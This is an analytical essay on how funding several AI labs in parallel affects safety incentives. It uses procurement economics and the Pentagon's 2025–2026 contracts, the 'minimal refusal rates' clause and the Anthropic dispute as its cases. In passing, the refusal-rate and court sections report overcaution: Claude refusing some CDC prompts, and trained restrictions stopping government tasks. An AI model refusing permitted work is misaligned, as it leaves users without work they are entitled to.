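# Government contracts with several AI developers at once, and what they do to safety incentives

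## Why governments fund several suppliers at once, and what safety means here

A government makes parallel bets when it funds several suppliers to solve the same problem at the same time. Defence ministries have done this for aircraft and missiles, and space agencies have done it for spacecraft. Since July 2025, the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) has done it with several AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Parallel bets protect the buyer (the agency that awards and manages the contracts) if any one supplier fails. They also make the suppliers rivals. Rivalry can make suppliers more or less careful and discourage them from sharing what they have learned, and under some conditions the suppliers can collude. No study has measured these effects for AI contracts. The evidence comes from older defence and space programmes, formal models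 and an experiment on AI races, so most conclusions about AI are inferences from other fields.

Suppliers can compete at different stages of a programme. During research, each supplier pursues its own design and the buyer compares the results. Once a product exists, the buyer may qualify a second source, meaning another supplier able to make that product or a direct substitute. A competition can end in a split award, where two or more winners divide the work, or a winner-take-all award, where one supplier gets all of it. Many programmes mix these forms. For the F-22 fighter, the US military supported several designs on paper and then two full-scale prototypes, only one of which went into production (Scherer 2011, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*).

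### The economic case for parallel research

The economist Richard Nelson set out the standard argument for funding several suppliers at once in 1961, using a hypothetical fighter aircraft. The Air Force must build prototypes to learn which designs are good, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. A prototype has a 0.4 chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, and a 0.6 chance of proving to be a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. A buyer that builds one prototype can expect to spend $90 million and 58 months in all, compared with $88 million and 50.8 months if it builds two at once. The second prototype costs $10 million, but it raises the chance of having at least one good design from 0.40 to 0.64, which cuts the expected cost of later development by $12 million.

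Beyond two prototypes, finishing sooner costs more. A third prototype cuts the expected time to about 46 months but raises the expected cost to about $91 million. Nelson assumed that the Air Force would pay $1 million for each month saved, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, trying the designs one after another. The Air Force could build one prototype, drop it if it is poor, build another, and stop at the third whatever the result. That plan costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. A patient buyer would choose it. If each month of delay costs $1 million, however, a parallel plan is cheaper, at about $137 million against $146 million. Parallel funding therefore mostly saves the buyer time, and the more valuable the finished product, the more approaches are worth funding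 together. Scherer also found that the case for a sequence is stronger when lessons from one finished project can be used in the next, while the case for parallel work is stronger when simultaneous projects can share lessons. Rivals have reasons to keep what they learn to themselves, which reduces the benefit of sharing.

The atomic bomb project is probably the best-known example of funding several approaches at once. In 1942 US authorities were backing five ways of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four of them into production. The ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge, one of the two favourites in December 1941, proved intractable within a year.

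An earlier memorandum, Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), listed the conditions that favour the strategy: the buyer wants a large technical advance, nobody is sure which approach will work, and prototypes are cheap next to the whole system. Nelson wrote it for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. AI meets the last condition in an unusual way. A leading model is very expensive to develop, but the labs' commercial customers cover much of that cost, so an extra supplier is probably cheap for the government. Adding a supplier is often more expensive in weapons production. CSBA's *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, a study from a Washington defence think tank, notes that with a second supplier the buyer pays for development twice and each supplier makes fewer units at a higher cost per unit.

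### What accidents do to the sum

Nelson's example leaves out accidents. A simpler example, with illustrative figures, shows what accidents change. Suppose the first success is worth 1,000 to the buyer and further successes add nothing. Each project costs 100 and succeeds independently with probability 0.4. The first project then adds 0.4 × 1,000 = 400 in expected value. The second helps only if the first fails, so it adds 0.6 × 400 = 240. The third adds 144 and the fourth about 86. The fourth costs more than it adds, so the buyer funds three.

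If each project also has a 2% chance of an accident that does harm worth 3,000, its expected loss from accidents is 60, and the best number of projects falls to two. In the final case, rivalry also changes the accident rate.

| Projects funded | Value added by the last one | Net value, no accidents | Net value, 2% accident rate | Net value if rivalry raises the rate to 4% | Net value if rivalry lowers the rate to 1% |
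|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 240 | 440 | 320 | 200 | 380 |
| 3 | 144 | 484 | 304 | 124 | 394 |
| 4 | 86 | 470 | 230 | −10 | 350 |

A single project has no rival, so its accident rate stays at 2% throughout. If suppliers in competition take less care and the rate doubles, two projects are worth 200 and the buyer should fund only one. If they take more care and the rate halves, the buyer should fund three. Two projects are better than one only if the accident rate under competition is below about 3.3%. The probability of technical success and the price of a project are the same in all these cases, so the best number of projects depends on how rivalry changes care, which Nelson's argument does not cover.

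The figures also overstate the benefit of funding several projects, because they treat the projects as independent. If all the suppliers use much the same method, they will tend to fail together, so each extra project adds less benefit than the table shows but still brings its full share of accident risk.

### Three things people mean by safety

Model safety is how unlikely an AI system is to cause harm through error, misbehaviour or misuse. Use limits are contract terms by which a lab forbids certain uses of its model, however reliable the model is. Readiness to refuse is how often a model declines requests. Public debate about military AI often treats these as one subject, but a lab can change any one of them with little effect on the others.

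The lab Anthropic defended two use limits in February 2026, for different reasons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), opposed mass domestic surveillance as "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would apply even to a flawless model. He opposed fully autonomous weapons largely because current systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, though he said such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. This second limit depends on a judgement about model safety, so better models, with the oversight he also asked for, could in principle remove the need for it.

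How often a model refuses requests is also different from how safe it is. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes versions of Claude that "refuse less" when handling classified material and that went through the same safety testing as its other models. By the company's own account, then, fewer refusals did not mean a less safe model. An analyst who asks for a summary of a secret report gains nothing from a refusal. But refusals do affect safety where misuse is the danger, since a model that refuses nothing will also help someone with bad intentions.

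Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's remarks in January 2026 show how easily different meanings of safety can be confused. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI employed securely and lawfully, and said the department would not employ models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Albergotti (2026), in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies*, cited a person familiar with Hegseth's thinking who said he had Anthropic in mind. "Won't allow" could mean that the model refuses a prompt or that its developer forbids the use by contract. One passage of Hegseth's memo on AI, quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, covers both ideological "tuning", which concerns how a lab trains its model, and "usage policy constraints", which concern what the lab's terms forbid.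 To deal with the constraints, he ordered officials to adopt standard "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose without further limits set by the lab.

Part of the confusion arises because a lab can enforce a use limit through the model itself. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Anthropic's restrictions were both in its contract terms and in safeguards built into Claude. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) described a contract that permits all lawful purposes, with some stated restrictions, and a separate set of technical controls. OpenAI runs the model only on cloud servers, uses programs called classifiers to screen inputs and outputs, and keeps its own cleared staff involved. It added that other labs had weakened their guardrails and relied mainly on usage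 policies, though it named none in that sentence and had its own deal to defend. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, lists model refusals, external classifiers and on-site engineers among the protections around Claude Gov as well, and notes that nobody outside knows whether the contract guaranteed Anthropic's engineers their role or merely allowed it.

A lab can drop a use limit to win a contract without making its model less reliable, and it can skip a month of testing without changing the contract. Evidence that competition weakens use limits is therefore weak evidence about its effect on reliability, and vice versa. Use limits are also easier for the buyer to check. An official can read them and count refusals, but it is much harder to know how likely a model is to fail badly in a situation nobody has tried.

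### Hidden quality

Economists have studied hidden quality in other trades, meaning quality that the buyer cannot measure well enough to write into an enforceable contract. Much of model safety seems to be of this kind. A supplier whose pay depends on what the buyer can measure has a reason to neglect the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can check whether the job finished on time but cannot measure attention to detail. For a fixed price, the contractor will do a certain amount of work and does not mind how he divides it between the two. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all his work into finishing on time. If a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, the owner should pay a fixed price with no bonus, even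 when the contractor does not mind financial risk.

Those assumptions are strong. In a milder version of their model some unmeasured work survives, and the best bonus shrinks without always vanishing. If risk and measurement error play no part, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

bonus = (value of measured work) − (value of hidden work) × (hidden work displaced).

Suppose an extra unit of measured work, such as speed, is worth 10 to the buyer, an extra unit of hidden work, such as care, is worth 12, and each extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of hidden work. The buyer should pay 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4 per unit of measured work. If it pays the full 10, it gets more speed and less care than it wants. The buyer can also reward speed if it is able to specify and check quality. Commercial construction contracts often reward timely completion, which Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute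 to standardised work that lets buyers make those checks. Another option is to give the tasks that are hard to measure to someone else. For AI, that would suggest paying a separate body to look for dangerous failures, though Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about jobs within firms.

A supplier may neglect hidden quality even with no bonus to distract it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, consider a contractor who receives an agreed price and can look for ways to cut costs without breaking the contract. Effort *e* saves *c(e)* and lowers quality by *b(e)*. For society as a whole, the contractor should stop when the saving from one more unit of effort, minus the damage, just covers the cost of that effort: *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. But he keeps the saving while the government suffers the damage, so he continues until *c′(e) = 1*, which is too far. Suppose effort that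 costs him 5 saves 10 and does 8 of damage. He goes ahead because he gains 5, although the government loses 8. He also puts too little effort into improving quality, because he must bargain with the government over payment for any improvement and on average keeps half the gain.

Their main application is prisons. In one of their cases, ESMOR won a contract to run an immigration detention centre in New Jersey by underbidding a competitor, partly by assuming it would pay lower wages. The contract specified what kinds of worker to hire, but ESMOR could still hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses without violating it. ESMOR did breach the contract's training requirements, which the government did not do all it could to enforce. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. In this case, the companies competed on price before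 the contract was awarded, and the quality that suffered was hard to judge from a bid.

Hart and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about weapons, favouring private suppliers because innovation matters a great deal and the buyer can set precise performance requirements that limit the damage from cost-cutting. An AI model resembles both cases. A buyer can write a required score on a capability test into a contract, as it can for the range of a missile. Rare failures in unfamiliar conditions are more like the conduct of prison guards, which is hard to specify in a contract. If so, an ordinary performance contract would shift a lab's effort towards capability, though this is an inference from their theory and nobody has tested it on AI contracts.

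### How a rival changes a supplier's behaviour

Hart and colleagues discussed competition between suppliers but left it out of their formal model. Where customers can judge quality for themselves and go elsewhere, a supplier that cuts corners loses business. They expected this to work well for schools and much less well for hospitals, because patients often cannot tell whether a hospital has withheld care to save money. In a footnote they add that a government with many similar contractors can switch when one does a bad job. Having a rival supplier therefore helps a buyer that can see poor quality but could not prove it in court, because switching does not require proof. If the buyer cannot see poor quality, though, it may move its money to whichever supplier cut quality the most.

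Suppliers that fear being replaced therefore respond to what the buyer notices. A supplier can lose its contract over a public accident, so it has reason to spend money on prevention, which can improve its work. But the same fear can discourage it from reporting a defect that only it knows about, because a rival could use the report against it.

A supplier may also gain by being first or best, and this reward is largest under a winner-take-all award. The reward can lead to better designs. Lorell and Levaux (1998), in *The Cutting Edge*, examined nearly all the jet fighters and bombers that US industry had developed since 1945 and reported that intense competition among three or more firms promoted innovation. But testing slows a supplier down in a race, and models of AI races are built on that trade-off. A split award narrows the gap between winning and losing, which weakens both the temptation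 to hurry and the incentive to excel.

Having two suppliers also lets the buyer compare them. A buyer with only one supplier has trouble telling a hard problem from a poor effort. If two suppliers do the same task under the same tests, the buyer can judge each one's failure rate against the other's and see some aspects of quality that were hidden before. Fear of replacement can then give suppliers a reason to improve safety, but only if the buyer collects safety results and gives them weight when it awards the next contract.

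Finally, rivals have a chance to coordinate, perhaps without talking to each other. Anton and Yao (1992), in *Coordination in split award auctions*, analysed contests in which the buyer may divide production between two suppliers or give it all to one. The price of a split is the sum of what the two suppliers ask for their shares, so either can block it by asking a high price. Suppose each offers to do the whole job for 100. If one asks 50 for half and the other asks 60, the split costs 110 and the buyer gives everything to one of them. A split happens only if both suppliers' bids allow it, so their bids end up coordinated. In an earlier model, where suppliers know each other's costs, Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, found "strong collusive features" in split awards, but also found that a buyer may still prefer a split because of its effect on what suppliers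 invest beforehand.

Later work is more favourable to split awards. *Split-award procurement auctions with uncertain scale economies* (2009) gives conditions under which the buyer and the suppliers all do better than under a winner-take-all auction, and checks the theory against bids from a US defence procurement. But CSBA found that contractors can bid higher than they otherwise would because of the number of rounds, the quantity in each, and the shares that go to winner and loser. These results all concern price. Suppliers that can settle on a price without communicating might also settle on a level of care. It could be a low level that suits them both, or a higher one that neither would risk paying for alone.

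## The Pentagon's contracts with several AI labs, 2025 to 2026

The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) agreed to fund four AI labs in 2025, signing with OpenAI in June and with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July. In its announcement, CDAO (2025) said the labs would help it develop "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It described the uses only as "a variety of mission areas".

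The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describes the three July awards in identical words, and the OpenAI notice uses almost the same wording. Each lab would develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", which covers both combat and office work. The department is funding parallel efforts, but the goal is much less specific than it was for Nelson's fighter aircraft. The notices include no test for choosing among the four labs.

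Each award is an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most standard US government procurement rules. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes this type of agreement as a flexible but legally binding way to fund prototypes. With fewer standard rules, the two sides decide more of the terms themselves, so a safety requirement will probably appear only if one of them asks for it.

This form of contract also saves time, and CDAO presented the awards as proof that defence buying could "move at the speed of emerging technology". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the pace left too little time for testing. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she said that testing and risk assessment usually take significantly longer than the timescales of these four contracts,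 and that the department had recently halved its operational testing office.

### How much money the department committed

Each agreement has a $200 million ceiling, the most the department can pay without changing the agreement. At the time of each award, the department legally committed ("obligated") $1,999,998. It had therefore committed about $8 million to the four labs together, or 1% of their combined $800 million ceiling. The rest depended on options that the department might never exercise, as Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out at the time.

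The most recent public record is for OpenAI's contract, listed as *HQ08832590012* in HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts. The department had still obligated only $2.0 million by 31 March 2026, though it had extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, and raised the potential value by one dollar. HigherGov's entries for Anthropic and xAI, *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*, were last updated in August 2025. They list the same $2.0 million for each company, with two-year terms ending in July 2027.

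When OpenAI won its award, Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted it with large Pentagon IT contracts that have huge announced values but guarantee only a small part of the money. Nine months later, the award looked much like those contracts, with only a small part of its announced value committed in public records. The true total could be higher, because spending on classified work may not appear in those records. A little-noticed OpenAI agreement with US Cyber Command for "AI platform training" committed more money than the better-known award. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists it at $3.5 million for one year, all of it obligated.

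The labs' other income has grown quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year. If the department had paid the full contract ceiling over two years, its $100 million a year would have been 1% of OpenAI's revenue at that rate. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Anthropic's were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*) and Anthropic took in $16.8 billion (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026).

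| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly pace of revenue, autumn 2026 | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| Full ceiling, spread over two years, as a share of revenue | 0.12% | 0.2% |
| Time needed to earn the $200 million ceiling | about 22 hours | about 35 hours |
| Time needed to earn the $2 million obligated at award | about 13 minutes | about 21 minutes |

Google belongs to a much larger company and depends on its award even less. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which also sells rocket launches to the department, so it probably depends on the government for more than its AI contract.

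Sums this small give the department little power over how a lab builds its main models. Suppose it made 10% of the full ceiling a fee at risk, meaning profit it may withhold if the supplier performs badly. A lab that did badly on safety would lose $20 million. If a month of extra testing cost Anthropic 1% of a month's revenue, or about $68 million, the company would save money by skipping the tests and giving up the fee. The department could still use $20 million to buy specific work, such as tests on military tasks that no commercial customer would ask for.

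The labs seem to want government business for reasons other than the fee. In August 2025 GSA, the agency that buys for much of the US government, announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). In September it announced that xAI would offer its Grok models to federal agencies for $0.42 per organisation (GSA, 2025). The labs' reasons probably include reputation, early knowledge of what the government plans to buy, and larger contracts later.

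The department can therefore influence a lab by granting or refusing access, and it can also threaten the lab's sales to other customers. In February 2026 it barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held the ban unlawful in August, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A buyer with several labs under contract can make such threats more easily, because it loses less if one lab leaves.

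### What the labs agreed to supply

Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026. The Intercept sued for the contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages covering the original 2025 agreements and later amendments. The government heavily redacted many of the pages. It also added new items to the agreements as the work went on and redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

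All four agreements include a provision on "information sharing". The department may give each lab test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, each lab comments on the department's AI strategy and briefs officials on how its models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief the department on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four labs would join the department in tabletop exercises, which are discussions of simulated scenarios.

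The labs also agreed to supply "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", predicting the dangers their coming models might bring so that the department could avoid "strategic surprise" and reduce the risks. Of the terms The Intercept describes, this is the clearest case of the department paying for safety-related work. But none of the published terms makes a lab's payment depend on how safe its model turns out to be. Nor do they include a safety gate, meaning a test or certification that a supplier must pass before it is paid or allowed to operate. The redacted passages could contain either kind of term.

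The official notices describe the awards as "fixed amount" agreements, so Hart and colleagues' warning about cost-cutting under an agreed price applies to them.

Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest, and that she preferred independent assessment. She thought the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and focused on risks that suited the labs, such as an AI arms race. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has raised a wider concern that industry leaders are taking a greater role in testing and overseeing technology they have a financial stake in.

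Having four labs could reduce this problem. If the department asked all of them the same questions and one gave a very different answer, officials would know where to look more closely. But a lab that warns of a flaw in its own next model gives the department a reason to prefer a rival. The lab risks less by warning about dangers that all labs share, or about foreign competitors, and this is roughly the pattern Khlaaf complained of.

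### What the labs can learn from each other, and from use

The published terms do not provide for the labs to learn from one another. Information passes between each lab and the department, and The Intercept does not report whether the tabletop exercises brought the labs together. The department could share lessons itself. If one lab's model kept misreading a certain kind of intelligence report, for example, officials could add such reports to the test data they give the other three, though corporate confidentiality would probably limit what they could say about the cause. Scherer found that parallel projects are worth more when they share lessons, and these agreements appear to leave that sharing to the department's discretion.

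A lab may not learn how its own model fails. According to the court order, Claude Gov's monitoring system gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot intervene. The company cannot directly see how the department uses the model and has no technical means to enforce its use limits. Neither side disputed this finding, which qualifies earlier press reports that Anthropic had also built the limits into Claude. According to The Intercept, a Bloomberg journalist asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know.

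Engineers who work alongside military users could fill part of this gap. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's agreement provides for embedded engineers to help government staff use the system. OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The engineers may see failures that nobody thought to test for. They also make the lab harder to replace, which weakens the buyer's threat to switch. The department has no stated plan for telling other labs what one lab's engineers notice.

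### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One released document suggests that the department wanted OpenAI's model to turn down fewer requests. The document, an updated version of the OpenAI agreement labeled P00003, requires OpenAI to deliver "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models" and defines those models as ones that suit national security uses and "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* also describes a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026, in which OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003.

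OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it. A department spokesman said the phrase does not appear in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

The government changed its account of P00003 several times. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon first confirmed that P00003 was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no firm date. The amendment of 27 February has the same heading on testing and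 refinement, but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

Until the government releases the final text, it will therefore remain unclear whether the clause was ever binding. The Intercept also has a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, which it disclosed in its reporting. But OpenAI itself says the department proposed the language, so there is little doubt that the department asked for it.

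The request may have had an ordinary purpose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. According to the court order, Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and there is no sign in the record that the agency was unhappy with the result. A military analyst could easily have the same problem. Khlaaf was more concerned and said that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used".

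A target for refusals rewards labs for something the buyer can count. If refusals decide which labs keep the work, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that labs will neglect errors that nobody measures, such as a confident wrong answer about an unfamiliar military target. A contract could avoid some of this by listing the requests a model must answer and those it must still refuse.

OpenAI's February amendment also has a "System Oversight" section, but the government redacted all of it, so outsiders cannot tell who oversees what. It may concern the company's own safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on the day of the deal that the government would let OpenAI build its own "safety stack", a layered system of protections.

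None of the papers released for Google or xAI contains an oversight section. This is limited evidence that their terms differ from OpenAI's, because OpenAI's is the only agreement for classified networks in the release. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent papers. If those also lack an oversight section, that would suggest OpenAI obtained an oversight term that its rivals either did not ask for or did not get, and still won the work.

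### Eight companies for the classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA. It added Oracle later that day. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the agreements cover networks for secret and more highly classified data. Some of the companies already had contracts and others were still settling the details. The department did not disclose what it would pay them, if anything. Anthropic was not included because of its dispute with the department over limits on use.

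Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on television that morning that it is "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that one partner had not wanted to work with the department in the way the department wanted. He called the aim "diversity of supply". Nelson's buyer did not know which design would work, whereas Michael worried that a supplier with a working product might refuse the buyer's terms. The May agreements are therefore closer to qualifying second sources than to parallel research.

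Protecting the department against refusal also weakens safety, because a supplier that it can easily replace has less power to insist on any condition, whether for commercial convenience or because its model is not ready for a certain use. In a letter to Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren cited press reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections (Warren (2026)).

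The eight companies are not all substitutes for one another. Michael divided them into developers of proprietary models, open-source developers, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A cloud company can keep a model running if another data centre fails, but it offers no protection against a flaw in the model. The department needs models from different developers, with different flaws, to protect against that. The number of substitutes depends on the task, and the department has not published a count.

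### GenAI.mil

The department's staff use these models mainly through GenAI.mil, a secure platform for unclassified work that opened in December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model on it, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon. Claude was not added, because the department required a clause allowing any lawful use and Anthropic would not drop its last two use limits. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). An official told Vincent that the department wants to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier that is hard to leave.

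Google had GenAI.mil to itself for almost nine months. OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT was coming to the platform (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026), but staff could not use it until August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). By July the platform had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). Being approved first let Google become familiar to users months before other labs, which gives every lab a reason to prepare early for the next approval.

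All three models had to meet Impact Level 5, a standard for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. It covers the security of the data and of the system that stores it, so a model can pass and still invent a regulation or misjudge a threat. The delay shows that the department will hold a lab back until it meets a requirement, even while officials talk of moving "at wartime speed". A similar requirement for model safety would need agreed tests of how models behave, which are harder to write than rules for storing data.

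Staff can now choose between three models, so the developers will probably compete on quality to some extent. Users can judge part of that quality. Someone who asks for help with a travel form will notice if the form is wrong and can try another model next time. But a planner who receives a plausible but mistaken summary of a long document may never find out. The planner is in much the same position as the hospital patients in Hart and colleagues' example.

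### How the department chooses and compares suppliers

Warren's letter, dated 6 July 2026, asked how the department had selected the eight companies and whether all of them had the same terms. She asked specifically about Reflection, which had not publicly released any AI model when the department selected it. She also asked whether talks with any other companies had failed, and whether the department had offered the eight any terms that it had not offered Anthropic. The contract databases are little help on selection, because they list the 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as competed but give the number of bidders as "not applicable".

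She also asked how the department decides, once contracts are awarded, which model to use for a given purpose, and what internal tests it runs to compare "the accuracy and soundness of models from different providers". When it announced the May agreements, the department had offered only usage figures as evidence of success: more than 1.3 million staff, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of AI agents in five months. A lab that competes on those figures gains by making its model quick, agreeable and easy to use, but gains from making it reliable only when users notice errors.

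The department had already paid for some of what it needs to compare the labs' models properly. The 2025 agreements allow it to give each lab test data for military uses, and at least four labs were working on the same broad task at the same time. It could therefore run the same tests on every model and use the results when awarding more work. Because the fees are so small, future access would probably influence the labs more than a bonus would.

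## How rival labs changed the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use

For a time Anthropic's Claude was the only advanced AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Over the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about two limits on Claude's use, and by the end of February 2026 rival labs had agreed to supply the same networks. The dispute is probably the clearest example so far of how a choice of suppliers affects a lab's power to set conditions. But the Pentagon also made threats that went well beyond switching suppliers, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of the competition.

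### The talks and the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later wrote that Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself could choose and strike a target. The defence department vetted Anthropic for 18 months and gave it a Top Secret clearance with those limits in force.

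In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged emails and draft contract language with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December to early March. Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He again objected to autonomous warfare because Claude was not reliable enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

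The two sides also disagreed about exceptions. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that getting an exception to one of the company's limits would require calling it in real time. He described this as an "approval role" in military operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Even so, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during an operation, even if the supplier usually granted the exception.

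Hegseth brought up the rival labs when he met Amodei on 24 February. He said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the department "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. According to a footnote in Warren's letter, Axios had reported the day before that xAI had a deal to put its Grok model on classified systems. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

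Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the department and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation soon afterwards. OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". The Intercept reported that Google and xAI also quickly reached follow-up deals.

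Talks with Anthropic continued for a few more days. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach an agreement.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government initially argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but dropped this argument after Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. Lin found that officials had violated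 the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She added that the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April its judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the split decisions barred Anthropic from defence contracts but let it work for other agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

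On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. He pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also cited a disagreement over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way. In his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

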